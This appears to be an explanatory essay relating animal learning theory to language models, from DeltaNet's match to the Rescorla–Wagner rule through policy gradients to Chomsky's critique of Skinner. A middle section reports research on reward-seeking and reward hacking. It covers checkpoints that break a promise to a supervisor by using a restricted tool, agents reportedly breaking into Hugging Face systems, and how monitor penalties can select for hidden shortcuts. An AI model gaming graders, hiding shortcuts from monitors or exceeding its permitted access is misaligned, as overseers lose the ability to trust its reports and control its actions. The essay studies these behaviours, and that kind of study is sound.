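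DeltaNet, a variant of linear attention, first reads the value the table already returns for the new key. It subtracts this from the new value and adds only the difference, multiplied by a rate, to the table. If the key is the cue, the value is the outcome and the table holds the associative strengths, the update is the Rescorla–Wagner rule term for term, as Qiao proves by substituting one set of symbols for the other. The update also produces blocking. With a rate of 0.3 and ten trials of A, an added cue B again gains 2.8% of the associative strength it gains in the control condition.

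Some large language models have layers of this kind. Qiao lists Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, which combine error-correcting layers with ordinary attention, and MiniMax-01, whose linear layers learn by contiguity with some forgetting. The error-correcting layers do not always follow the Rescorla–Wagner rule exactly. Qwen3-Next, for example, uses a version of DeltaNet that follows the rule only when its forgetting mechanism is switched off.

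A proof about an update rule does not guarantee that a trained network will behave as the rule predicts. Qiao therefore trained small models to recall random lists of cue–outcome pairs, then tested them on conditioning experiments that were not part of their training. The results for one-layer models were as follows.

| Test | DeltaNet | Plain linear attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|
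| Blocking (0 means none) | 0.259 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Share of old association left after re-pairing | 6.5% | 68.9% | 67.6% |
| Response lost in extinction | 13.9% | 0.3% | 94.2% |

To measure blocking, Qiao presented the added cue together with another cue that had a different outcome, and checked which outcome the model's answer favoured. Only the error-correcting models showed a clear effect. As the rule predicts, blocking in DeltaNet grew when the first cue had more trials on its own, while blocking in the other models hardly changed. The size of the effect was harder to predict. The model's key for two cues together was not the sum of their separate keys, and this accounted for much of the shortfall inside the attention layer.

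In the re-pairing test, a cue appeared five times with one outcome and then five times with another. DeltaNet almost completely replaced the old association, while the other two kinds of model blended the old and new outcomes. This difference could matter, for example, when a user corrects something said earlier in a conversation.

The update rule predicted extinction in the trained models much less well. The DeltaNet rule alone should have removed 97% of the response, but the trained DeltaNet models lost only 13.9%, and they lost 9.3% even when unrelated pairs replaced the extinction trials. Ordinary attention, which has no error-correcting rule, lost almost all of the response.

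Ordinary attention also came closer to animals in showing renewal. An animal's extinguished response often returns when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned the response, which suggests that extinction suppresses the original learning without erasing it. Qiao used one context marker during learning, another during extinction, and then brought back the original marker. With ordinary attention, the response recovered by 38.8% in one-layer models and 43.8% in two-layer models, beyond what simply adding the effects of the cue and the marker would produce. Eighteen of 21 error-correcting models showed no such recovery.

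This is because ordinary attention can still access the original tokens, whereas DeltaNet has overwritten its table. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, the best-known rule of animal learning, has the same limitation because it treats extinction as unlearning. A model that does not follow this rule can therefore resemble an animal more closely.

Another experiment separates two kinds of learning from error. Cues A and B are first followed by an outcome together, and then A is followed by it alone. A person might conclude that A was responsible and stop expecting anything from B. The DeltaNet rule leaves B's strength at 0.5, because it never changes the strength of an absent cue if the two cues' keys do not overlap. MesaNet, a design that finds the best fit to all the pairs so far at every step, reduces B's strength almost to zero. Fitting the same pairs more exactly is enough to produce this result,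 even though it resembles a change of mind about what caused the outcome.

Most language models rely on ordinary attention, which limits what these results can show about them. Ordinary attention has no rule for updating a table to compare with Rescorla–Wagner. It stores every key and value in full, regardless of prediction error, and it showed no blocking. Qiao's models had at most two layers, used artificial lists of numbers as cues, and lacked the further processing layers that language models place between their attention layers. Even an error-correcting memory doesn't match Rescorla–Wagner if it is itself a network with hidden layers, because the cues then share hidden weights and their strengths no longer simply add together.

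*Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (2025) applies the Rescorla–Wagner rule more loosely, to ordinary models. It uses the rule to describe how a model weighs different kinds of material in its context, with associative strength standing for the probability that the model bases its answer on a given kind. This description may be useful, but it is an analogy, whereas DeltaNet matches the rule exactly.

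### Signs of learning from error in large models

A single layer of ordinary attention does not correct errors, but many layers together might behave as if they did. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, tested this using a habit of human speakers. English speakers can say "I gave her a book" or "I gave a book to her", and people who have just heard one form tend to use it again. The effect is stronger when that form is unusual for the verb they heard it with. Many psychologists take this as a sign of learning from error, because an unexpected sentence produces a larger error.

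Language models showed the same pattern when such sentences appeared in their context. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) also found this pattern. Zhou, Frank and McCoy concluded that in-context learning can be viewed as a form of learning from error.

In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) then looked for the process inside models from Meta's Llama family. They recorded a model's internal activity after it had read several sentences of one form, and added this activity to the model while it read a new sentence on its own. From the middle layers onwards, this made the model favour the form of the earlier sentences. However, the shift was larger when the earlier verb already favoured that form, whereas learning from error predicts a smaller shift.

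The activity contained information about how far the form departed from the verb's usual preference. When the researchers changed that information, the model's preferences shifted as expected from an error-driven process. But adding the recorded activity alone did not reproduce the error-driven pattern. They recorded activity at only one word, so the process may take place elsewhere. For now, the evidence that large models learn from error within a prompt comes mainly from their behaviour and does not identify the rule they follow.

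### Testing models for conditioning

*IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested conditioning in large models more directly. Of its 300 items, 100 concern classical conditioning. In these, the model reads four turns of dialogue in which a cue comes with some outcome, often a bad one. Two turns on an unrelated subject follow, and then the cue returns without any reminder. In one kind of task, errors show that a certain directory is off limits, and the model should avoid it later. Only the model's first response counts, and another language model judges whether it shows the right behaviour.

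The 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 35.67% (Qwen-2.5-7B) and 69.67% (DeepSeek-R1) on these items. Qwen3-32B came second with 67.00%, followed by GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B with 64.00% each. GPT-4o scored 43.67% and Claude Opus 4.1 41.67%. Five doctoral students in computer science all scored 100%. Qin and colleagues conclude that language models "lack true conditioning".

The tasks probably don't measure conditioning. Pavlov's dogs received food, whereas these models read a description of something going wrong. Anyone who understands that a tool has failed four times can infer that it is better to use another one. The students' perfect scores also suggest inference, because four pairings would be unlikely to produce a reliable reflex in everyone, but four clear examples are enough for an intelligent reader to understand.

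The ranking gives some further support to this reading, since the six models with the highest conditioning scores can all write out their reasoning before they answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro can also do this, but it scored only 47.33%.

Low scores are also ambiguous. Models did worst on tasks that required them to suppress a habit. After a user had shown confusion, they avoided jargon only 4% of the time, but they chose a preferred directory 72% of the time. An associationist could say that four pairings are too few to overcome habits from pretraining. It is equally possible that the models did not infer that the user wanted simpler language for the rest of the conversation.

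A better test would add a sentence saying that someone has repaired the faulty tool. A model that had inferred the tool was unreliable should go back to using it at once, while one that had only acquired an aversion should lose it gradually as the tool kept working. The benchmark could also include items in which the cue and the failure both occur but never together. Without this comparison, a model that had only become more cautious after reading about failures could be credited with learning a link between the cue and the failure.

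*Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (Kolling, Vo and Toneva, 2025) used pairs of tokens instead of described events. Six base models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families were each given the same pair over and over, then given the first token alone to test whether they would predict the second. All six learned to do this, with accuracies between 90% and 100%.

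High accuracy is unsurprising because a model can succeed by copying whatever followed the token last time. The changes inside the models are more informative. Kolling and colleagues measured how similar the two tokens in each pair were in their patterns of internal activity, before and after learning. They chose pairs that ranged from very different to almost identical, in 17 bands of similarity with 12 pairs per band for each model.

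According to the simplest associative theory, tokens that occur together should become more alike. Many pairs did in the early repetitions, while accuracy was still rising. Once accuracy levelled off, pairs that started out moderately similar moved apart, while very different pairs still moved closer and very similar pairs changed little on average. Some neuroscientists have proposed the same pattern for human memory, arguing that the brain has to separate memories similar enough to confuse.

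For each pair, the researchers also estimated how closely the second token's pattern resembled those that other tokens would produce in the same position. When many other tokens were close competitors, the paired tokens moved further apart or moved together less.

These measurements come from each model's last layer, whose activity directly determines the next token. The model has to predict the second token in a pair after seeing the first, and the first after seeing the second, so their activity patterns may move apart simply because they have to produce different predictions. Kolling and colleagues made only preliminary checks of earlier layers.

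Two of the models also became less accurate with further repetition, Llama2-7b after 40 repetitions and Mistral-7b after 3,000, although the text still fitted within their context limits. The researchers do not know why. The decline is hard to reconcile with Thorndike's law of exercise, under which repetition strengthens a connection. The Rescorla–Wagner rule does not predict it either, because once the learner fully expects the second token, the error is zero and further repetitions should change nothing.

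## Reinforcement and the law of effect

In Skinner's account, animals learn from the consequences of their behaviour. If a pigeon gets food when it stretches its neck, it stretches its neck more often. Behaviourists who extend this account to language models treat every correction in training as a consequence of something the model did, which would make gradient descent a mechanical form of Thorndike's law of effect. The comparison works well for training that scores the model's outputs, but badly for pretraining.

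### Pretraining supplies the answer

During pretraining the model does not write anything, and its guesses have no effect on what it reads next. After "To be or not to", the correct token is "be" whether the model favoured "be" or "go", and the training program moves to the next position with "be" in place.

Pretraining is closer to the situation of Pavlov's dog than to that of the pigeon. The pigeon gets food because it stretched, whereas the dog got food after the metronome whether or not it salivated. Gradient descent is a general method for lowering a loss, and whether it reinforces responses depends on what the loss measures. In pretraining, the loss measures how badly the model predicted a text that someone else had written.

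A behaviourist could count the model's probabilities as the response and the loss as its consequence, since the size of the correction depends on the model's prediction. But the correction also includes the right answer, unlike the food used to reward a pigeon. A pigeon has to make a movement before anyone can reward it, while pretraining can raise the probability of a word the model would never have written.

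In Skinner's account of speech, people say things and listeners' reactions select among them. Roitblat's version of the "Mozart" example has no such selection. The model learns to produce "Mozart" because the name followed similar descriptions in its training text, even if the model had never produced it before. This weakens Skinner's explanation of where new behaviour comes from. The people who wrote the text may have been rewarded for it, as a behaviourist might argue, but then the law of effect explains their behaviour rather than the model's. This does not undermine the broader claim that a learning history explains the model's answers, because a history of examples can explain a response just as a history of rewards can.

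### The policy-gradient update

Reinforcement learning, or training on scores, was once a small addition to pretraining. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that, on balance, it now uses more computing power than pretraining, much of it to generate attempts. Beam, one of the models Lambert describes, made more than 100 million attempts. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) calls reinforcement learning "in its formal structure, a behaviourist learning system".

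*Watch a Brain Learn* (Bhatia and Banerjee, 2026) illustrates the law of effect with a simulated creature that has four neurons and learns to steer towards light. Three numbers set its wiring, and they change slightly at random before each trial. After the trial, they shift in the direction of the random change if the trial went better than earlier ones, and in the opposite direction if it went worse.

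In a language model, the random variation is in the answers, because the program draws each token at random according to its probability. A scorer gives each answer a number, the reward, and the program applies the policy-gradient update:

change in weights = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the sampled answer

The baseline is the expected reward for the prompt, often the average over several attempts. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the log probability of the model's answer would rise if that weight increased slightly. An answer's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so in the basic version the same reward applies to every token, including those that did not contribute to it.

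Suppose a user asks for 17 × 3 and the model has only two possible answers, "51" with probability 0.2 and "41" with probability 0.8. The scorer gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, so the expected reward is 0.2, which is used as the baseline. The model converts the two answers' scores into probabilities, and for simplicity training can change only these scores. The learning rate is 0.5.

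If the model answers "51", the reward is 0.8 above the baseline. Raising the score for "51" raises the logarithm of its probability at a rate of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and raising the score for "41" lowers it at the same rate. The score for "51" therefore rises by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the score for "41" falls by the same amount. The probability of "51" goes from 20% to about 32%.

If the model answers "41" instead, the reward is 0.2 below the baseline. The score for "41" falls by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 and the score for "51" rises by the same amount, which raises the probability of "51" to about 20.6%. A wrong answer therefore also makes the right one more likely, but by much less than a right answer does, because its reward is closer to the baseline.

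This is close to what Thorndike described. It also has the property that explained blocking: once "51" has a probability of 0.99, another correct answer is only 0.01 above the baseline and changes almost nothing. The baseline can also turn a good score into a punishment. If "51" earned 10 and "41" earned 9, the baseline would be 9.2, and answering "41" would make that answer less probable.

For small steps, the law of effect can be proved for this update. The update changes the logarithm of the sampled answer's probability by the learning rate × (reward − baseline) × the squared length of the gradient. A squared length is never negative, so the answer becomes more probable if its reward was above the baseline and less probable if it was below. Skinner defined reinforcement by its effect on behaviour, which risks making the law true by definition, but here the scorer sets the reward before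 anyone knows how the model's behaviour will change.

The same mathematics gives the exact difference from pretraining. Suppose the program let the model guess the token after "To be or not to", with a reward of 1 for "be" and 0 for anything else. On average, the update would push the weights in the same direction as pretraining, but its size would be multiplied by the current probability of "be". If that probability were one in a thousand, learning would start a thousand times more slowly, because the model would hardly ever guess "be".

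Reward can act only on what the model tries, as *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* emphasises. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation in which an answer's probability changes in proportion to its current value. This resembles the equations that biologists use for populations in which fitter types multiply faster. The equation also includes the effects of learning from other answers, since the model uses many of the same weights for all of them. Thorndike's cats had to find the loop that opened the box by scratching at everything in reach, whereas a pretrained model begins with a large stock of plausible human answers, and reward selects among them and their variations.

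Under reinforcement learning, a model can also change in ways the reward does not score. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning allows the wording of a model's written reasoning to drift without limit, while fine-tuning on chosen examples does not. In experiments, the wording became strange when the model had to learn kinds of reasoning that training could not simply draw out of the base model. The law of effect can accommodate this, because reward reinforces odd wording that happens to accompany a correct answer as much as it reinforces the useful steps.

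### Whether reward becomes the goal

A training update also changes the processing inside the network that produces an answer. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. The trained system need not represent reward, let alone pursue it. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of an AI whose classifier detects trash near the centre of its view, which triggers a routine for grabbing it. Rewarding the AI for collecting trash would strengthen this connection without adding any thought of reward to it. In Thorndike's law, satisfaction likewise strengthens the connection between the box and the clawing without being part of it.

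Other results suggest that the reward alone does not determine what a system learns. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) put agents through more than 100 training sequences and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drove how the agents generalised.

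Turner's argument shows that pursuing reward is not inevitable, but training may still favour it. Working out what the grader (the program or model that scores answers) is likely to reward is useful on almost any task. Suppose a model does this in 5% of its attempts, and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.7 while the others earn 0.5. If training can change only how often the model takes this approach, the model will take it more often, though the increase will be slow at first because there are few such attempts to reinforce. The pressure on the approach's log-odds is proportional to 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.2, and becomes about five times as large once half the attempts use it.

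Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a general framework for measuring such pressures. The framework, which the researchers tested on several training setups, treats behaviour as a collection of traits and describes quantitatively why some become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

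If developers divide a fixed number of attempts equally among a hundred kinds of task, the model gets a hundredth of the practice at a trick that works on only one kind. It can practise attending to the grader on every kind, and this practice adds up if what the model learns on one kind of task carries over to the others. This extends the law of effect from single responses to traits that many different responses share.

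Goals other than reward could also spread in this way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least as plausible as caring about reward. High scores alone cannot show which one a model has, because different motivations can produce the same behaviour in training.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats that press a lever for food. A rat might press out of a habit reinforced by the food, or because it expects food. To find out which, experimenters made the food unappealing by pairing it with illness away from the lever, then let the rat press again without food. Rats often pressed less, as expected if they were pressing to get the food, although after long training they could keep pressing out of habit.

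Højmark and colleagues ran a comparable test on language models. The longer paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes it in detail. They used checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The test used documents about a fictional world in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. For example, programmers can build the same list in Python with a one-line list comprehension or a longer loop.

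The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. There were about 4,600 documents for each party's preference, including memos, news articles and academic papers. None showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no examples of this behaviour to imitate. The researchers measured reward-seeking as the difference between the two copies in how often they wrote comprehensions.

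In earlier trials, the documents gave only one party's preference, and models generalised it to other parties. A model might then write comprehensions to please its users, even though the documents had mentioned only the grader. Giving two parties opposing preferences solved this problem. To check the new measure, the researchers trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model most strongly favoured the preferences of the party it had been trained to please.

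Across 14 coding evaluations and three features of coding style, later o3 checkpoints sided with the grader more, on average, than earlier ones. When the documents described conflicts between other parties, the results changed comparatively little over training.

In a second experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time after fine-tuning on documents that described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if the documents described one that rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before this fine-tuning, so the change came mainly from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty, after which it broke the promise far less often.

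The two copies of each checkpoint had the same history of rewarded responses. They differed only in the documents they were trained on, and that training consisted of predicting tokens, with no reward for any answer. Past rewards alone therefore cannot explain why one copy kept its promise and the other broke it.

An associationist could propose that reinforcement learning linked coding tasks to the grader, and that the documents then linked the grader to comprehensions. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model on documents that describe the grader penalising comprehensions but mention no alternative. These links should still make comprehensions more common, whereas a model acting on what the documents mean should avoid them.

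A Skinnerian could also reply that reinforcement learning involves many tasks with different scoring rules, so it could have strengthened a general response of finding out what the grader rewards and doing that. This would explain why the tendency grew during training. But to predict which style of code a particular copy will write, we need to know what that copy takes the grader to reward. That is close to explaining its behaviour by a belief, which Foxall's definition of radical behaviourism excludes.

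This experiment therefore supports the view that the law of effect explains how a tendency grows, but not that it fully explains the answer the tendency produces. The result may not hold for every model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Højmark and colleagues also measured behaviour mainly on coding tasks and could not rule out other differences between the sets of documents.

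Reward-seeking differs from reward-hacking, which is earning a high score in unintended ways. Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that a boat in a racing game can spin in circles to collect points without any concept of reward. Conversely, a model may avoid cheating only because it expects the grader to catch it. Meinke, one of the researchers on the o3 study, argues that reward-seeking also explains why OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Training had surely never rewarded that act, but it might have rewarded smaller acts of the same kind, such as searching for hidden tests, and the agents might have generalised from those. This other possible explanation makes the break-in weaker evidence than the controlled comparison.

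### Penalties for detected cheating

Applying the law of effect also requires knowing which response the consequence depends on. Developers can use a monitor, such as another language model, to flag cheating during training and then penalise the flagged attempts. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

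For example, training might penalise any shortcut that a monitor finds mentioned in the model's written reasoning, such as making code pass its tests without doing the job. The model can then avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it.

Suppose a model solves a task properly in 50% of its attempts, takes a shortcut openly in 40% and takes one silently in 10%. Proper attempts earn 0.5 on average because some fail. Shortcuts earn 1, but a penalty of 1 reduces the reward for open ones to 0. The baseline is the average reward, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.35. Proper attempts are 0.15 above it, open shortcuts are 0.35 below it and silent shortcuts are 0.65 above it. Training therefore makes both proper attempts and silent shortcuts more common, but it reinforces each silent shortcut more strongly.

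Selection would favour silent shortcuts even if the model did not intend to hide anything and had no idea that anyone was reading its reasoning. A model that had worked out what the penalty depended on could change in the same way. To separate the two explanations, researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues, teaching one copy of the trained model that graders read its reasoning and another that they do not. If only past penalties matter, both copies should mention their shortcuts equally often.

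Hu and colleagues propose an alternative that uses no penalty. When the monitor flags an attempt, their method confines the resulting learning to extra weights, which the developers remove after training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) reports that the method worked on models with 135 million to 8 billion weights, in training environments where penalties taught models to cheat undetected. Removing the extra weights reduced or stopped the cheating while keeping the improvement on the intended tasks. Removing them could also prevent kinds of cheating that the monitor had been unable to detect.

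## What counts as the stimulus

To explain a response by the history of its consequences, a behaviourist also has to say which cue the response depends on. Noam Chomsky thought that Skinner's theory of speech broke down at this point. Chomsky's 1959 review of Skinner's book, which the journal *Language* reprinted as Chomsky (2024), *Verbal behavior by B. F. Skinner (review)*, argues roughly as follows:

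1. Psychologists can define a stimulus broadly, as any physical event the animal is able to react to, or narrowly, as an event that has a lawful relation to its behaviour.
2. On the broad definition, nobody has shown that behaviour follows laws, because attention, volition and whim have too much influence on it.
3. On the narrow definition, behaviour follows laws by definition, but most of what an animal does no longer counts as behaviour.
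4. Skinner uses the narrow definition. It works in the laboratory, where the experimenter controls the light and counts the lever presses. In ordinary speech, no one can identify the stimulus until the speaker has responded.
5. Skinner's laws therefore cannot predict what people say.

One of Chomsky's examples, which Roitblat also uses, is a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". The person might have said "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" instead, and Skinner would then have had to name some other property of the painting as the stimulus. Similarly, under Skinner's theory, the stimulus is redness if someone looking at a red chair says "red", and chairness if they say "chair". An object has as many properties as we have descriptions for it, so Skinner could find a stimulus for any remark this way.

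Chomsky accepted that behaviour could be described as a function of past and present input. He objected to Skinner's claim that this function was simple and that the speaker's internal organisation contributed very little to it.

Skinner never answered, but Kenneth MacCorquodale did in 1970. He described Skinner's book as a hypothesis that speech obeys the same laws as rats' lever-pressing, and admitted that no experiment had tested it directly. He pointed out that in Skinner's theory a stimulus only makes a response more probable. The response also depends on other variables, such as who is listening and what the speaker wants, so the same painting can lead to many different remarks under the same laws.

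This reply makes the theory consistent with the variety of things people say, but doesn't help predict them, because an observer rarely knows all the variables. The experiments that MacCorquodale lacked have since appeared. King (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*, cites a count of 369 empirical studies of Skinner's categories of speech between 2004 and 2016. But Chomsky had accepted that experimenters can control what a person responds to in "highly artificial cases", so the studies answer his objection only if their results extend to ordinary conversation.

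### Changing the prompt one word at a time

Developers can record a language model's entire input. While the weights stay fixed, the same context gives the same probabilities for the next token, apart from tiny rounding differences. A model's behaviour is therefore lawful even on the broad definition, and Chomsky's second premise does not apply to it. Researchers can also see the probability of every possible next token, whereas they hear only one of the remarks a person might have made about a painting.

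Suppose a model gives "Dutch" a high probability after "The gallery has a painting by Vermeer, who was". A researcher replaces "Vermeer" with "Monet", and the probability of "Dutch" falls. Replacing "gallery" with "museum" hardly changes that probability. The painter's name seems to be the cue. If it is, "Dutch" should stay probable with "Rembrandt", a name the researcher has not yet tried. The researcher can write down this prediction before seeing the result.

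Changing one word at a time can miss a cue. If the prompt mentions both Vermeer and Delft, either may be enough to produce "Dutch", so removing just one will make little difference. More generally, a word's effect can depend on any of the other words. So although a law connects whole prompts with answers, it may be nothing like the simple function Skinner had in mind.

### A table of every prompt

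A table of stored pairs would be the most direct way to connect prompts with answers, but a training text could fill only a tiny fraction of it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Most of these are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ prompts. A training text of ten trillion tokens has at most 10¹³ places where a prompt could begin, so it could contain at most one in ten million of them. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) suggests checking this with a Google search, which usually finds no exact match for a reasonable sentence.

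Ned Block's look-up machine is the extreme case of such a table. In Block's 1981 description, programmers write down every sensible conversation short enough to type in an hour, and the machine takes its replies from that list.

The machine links every possible history to a reply. It does not generalise from one conversation to another, and it works because the programmers have filled in every entry. Training covers almost none of the possible histories, so a language model can answer a new prompt only if it treats the prompt as similar to others. An associative account has to specify which similarities matter, and to avoid Chomsky's objection it has to do so before the model's answers are known.

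### Short word sequences

In the oldest proposal, the stimulus is the last few words. An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting which words followed the previous n − 1 words in a corpus. *Deep Learning for Physicists* puts the practical limit for n at four or five, because longer sequences are too rare to count. After "London is the biggest city in", a model with n = 3 uses only "city in", so "London" has no effect on its prediction.

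*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested a more flexible version. Each rule uses up to seven preceding tokens, and for each token it can require an exact match, leave the token out or accept any token in its place. This gives 378 rules. Nguyen trained a small language model on simple children's stories. At each position in 100 new stories, he then found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. That rule's most probable next token was the same as the model's 78% of the time, or 79% with a different measure of closeness. On Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

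However, Nguyen picked each rule after seeing the model's prediction, which is what Chomsky accused Skinner of doing. Nguyen says his rules describe the predictions but do not explain why one rule fits in one place and another elsewhere. He also tried a single method fixed in advance, which predicts from the longest run of recent tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training text. It matched the model only 56.7% of the time. The rules picked afterwards matched more often, partly because of hindsight and partly because they were more varied, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

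In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used one formula for all words instead of choosing a rule for each. The formula combines a word's overall frequency, its probability given the previous four words, and how similar its meaning is to that of the context. They fitted it to more than 1,400 saved copies of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. At its best, early in training, the formula explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' log probabilities. The share it explained then fell, though never below half. It fell most in the largest models, which by then were starting to do better than small ones on standard tests.

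Even the remaining half does not show that the models work by counting sequences. Any method that predicts ordinary text well will often agree with the counts, because sequences that were common in the counted text are also common in the text being predicted. Artificial text in which each sequence has its own arbitrary continuation is a better test, since only counting works there. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that the kind of network language models use did worse on such text than simple counting did.

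### Subjects and verbs

A verb's subject may be any distance away, so the cue a model has to use to make them agree, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", has no fixed position. People sometimes make mistakes such as "The key to the cabinets are rusty". *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) describes one explanation, in which the verb prompts a search of memory for a noun with certain features, such as being plural and being the subject. "Cabinets" is plural, so the search sometimes returns it even though it isn't the subject.

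Models also have trouble with agreement in complex sentences. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that they may therefore use specific patterns instead of a general rule. But people, who can certainly identify a subject, also find these sentences hard. The pattern of errors would be more informative than the number. According to *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), a noun between the subject and the verb reliably affects human readers only when the subject is singular and the sentence is ungrammatical. A model that simply matched the verb to the nearest noun would make errors just as often with plural subjects.

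Researchers can get clearer evidence by controlling the training text. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained small language models from scratch on sentences such as "my zebra by the yak swims", in which the subject and the nearest noun are always both singular or both plural, so either noun could serve as the cue for the verb. They then tested the models on sentences where the two nouns differ, such as those beginning "my zebra by the yaks". A model that had linked the verb to the nearest noun would choose "swim" and score 0%, while one that used the subject would score 100%. The models scored highly on this test.

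A harder task was to turn statements into questions. "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" whether one moves the first auxiliary verb or the main verb's auxiliary. Only the second method gives the right question for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The training examples of questions fitted both methods, although the models had also seen sentences like this one in a copying task. Models trained to predict every token gave the grammatical answer about 75% of the time, averaged over five training runs, and some runs reached 100%. Models with narrower training, such as predicting only the auxiliary, gave it much less often.

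Ahuja and colleagues also looked inside a partly trained model that scored 30% on the question task. Switching off one selection of its attention heads, the units that carry out attention, left a network that scored 100%. Switching off a different selection left a network that always moved the first auxiliary and scored 0%. The model therefore contained both methods, and both usually remained for the rest of training. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fitted only the grammatical method, they could no longer find a network that used the first-auxiliary method. An associationist can accept this as competition between cues, although one of the cues is a grammatical relation.

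The associationist might still suspect links between particular words, since "dogs" often comes before "are". Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tested this with two models that accept pictures as well as text. They introduced two invented nouns, one for a single imaginary creature and one for a group. The captions were the same apart from the noun, so only the pictures showed which noun was plural. Training changed only the numbers that represented the two new words.

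Both models then chose the correct verb more often than chance, even with three other nouns between the subject and the verb. They did better with familiar nouns. Still, neither invented noun had appeared in a text that showed whether it was singular or plural, so a link between the noun and a verb form could not have come from the two occurring together.

The result fits two linked associations, one from the picture to a category of plural nouns and another from that category to the verb. Researchers can test whether a model has such a category by changing the information about grammatical number inside it. If it does, the cue for the verb is the grammatical number of the subject, which is hardly the kind of physical stimulus Skinner wanted. But a grammarian can identify the subject before the model answers, so this account is not empty in the way Chomsky complained about.

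### Cues that change the effect of other cues

One cue can also determine the effect of another. Psychologists call the first cue an occasion setter when it signals whether an outcome will follow the second. *US specificity of occasion setting* (Bonardi, Bartle and Jennings, 2012) describes a task of this kind that animals can learn. After signal A, food follows cue x but not cue y, and after signal B, it follows y but not x.

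Adding up separate strengths fails here, as it did for the stairway light with two switches. A + x and B + y would each have to equal 1, while A + y and B + x would each have to equal 0. The same four strengths would then have to total both 2 and 0, which is impossible.

In configural theories such as Pearce's, A and x together form a new cue, which has its own link to food. In hierarchical theories, A acts on the link between x and food, making it easier for x to call food to mind. Bonardi and colleagues compared the two in 16 rats. One light signalled that a certain sound would bring sugar, and another that a different sound would bring oil. The rats also heard two new sounds, one followed by sugar and one by oil.

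When the researchers later combined the lights with the new sounds, the rats responded more if the light and the sound had gone with the same food. This difference did not appear until the third test, but a further experiment repeated the result. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the original sounds and replaced the lights with others that had merely come before the food. This favours the hierarchical theory, because it suggests that the lights and the sounds played different roles.

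An instruction such as "answer in French" could work like an occasion setter for a language model, changing how it responds to the rest of the prompt. Learning theory can therefore account for such cues. But the rats had 16 sessions of 72 trials before they first heard the new sounds, whereas a user gives an instruction once.

### Random and swapped labels

Researchers can measure how quickly a prompt changes a model's response by giving the model labelled examples, such as several film reviews each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a new review to label. In 2022, Min and colleagues assigned the labels in such prompts at random and found that accuracy hardly fell, so the models they tested cannot have depended much on how the prompt paired reviews with labels. The models probably used the examples to recognise the task, then relied on what they had learned about praise and complaint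 in pretraining.

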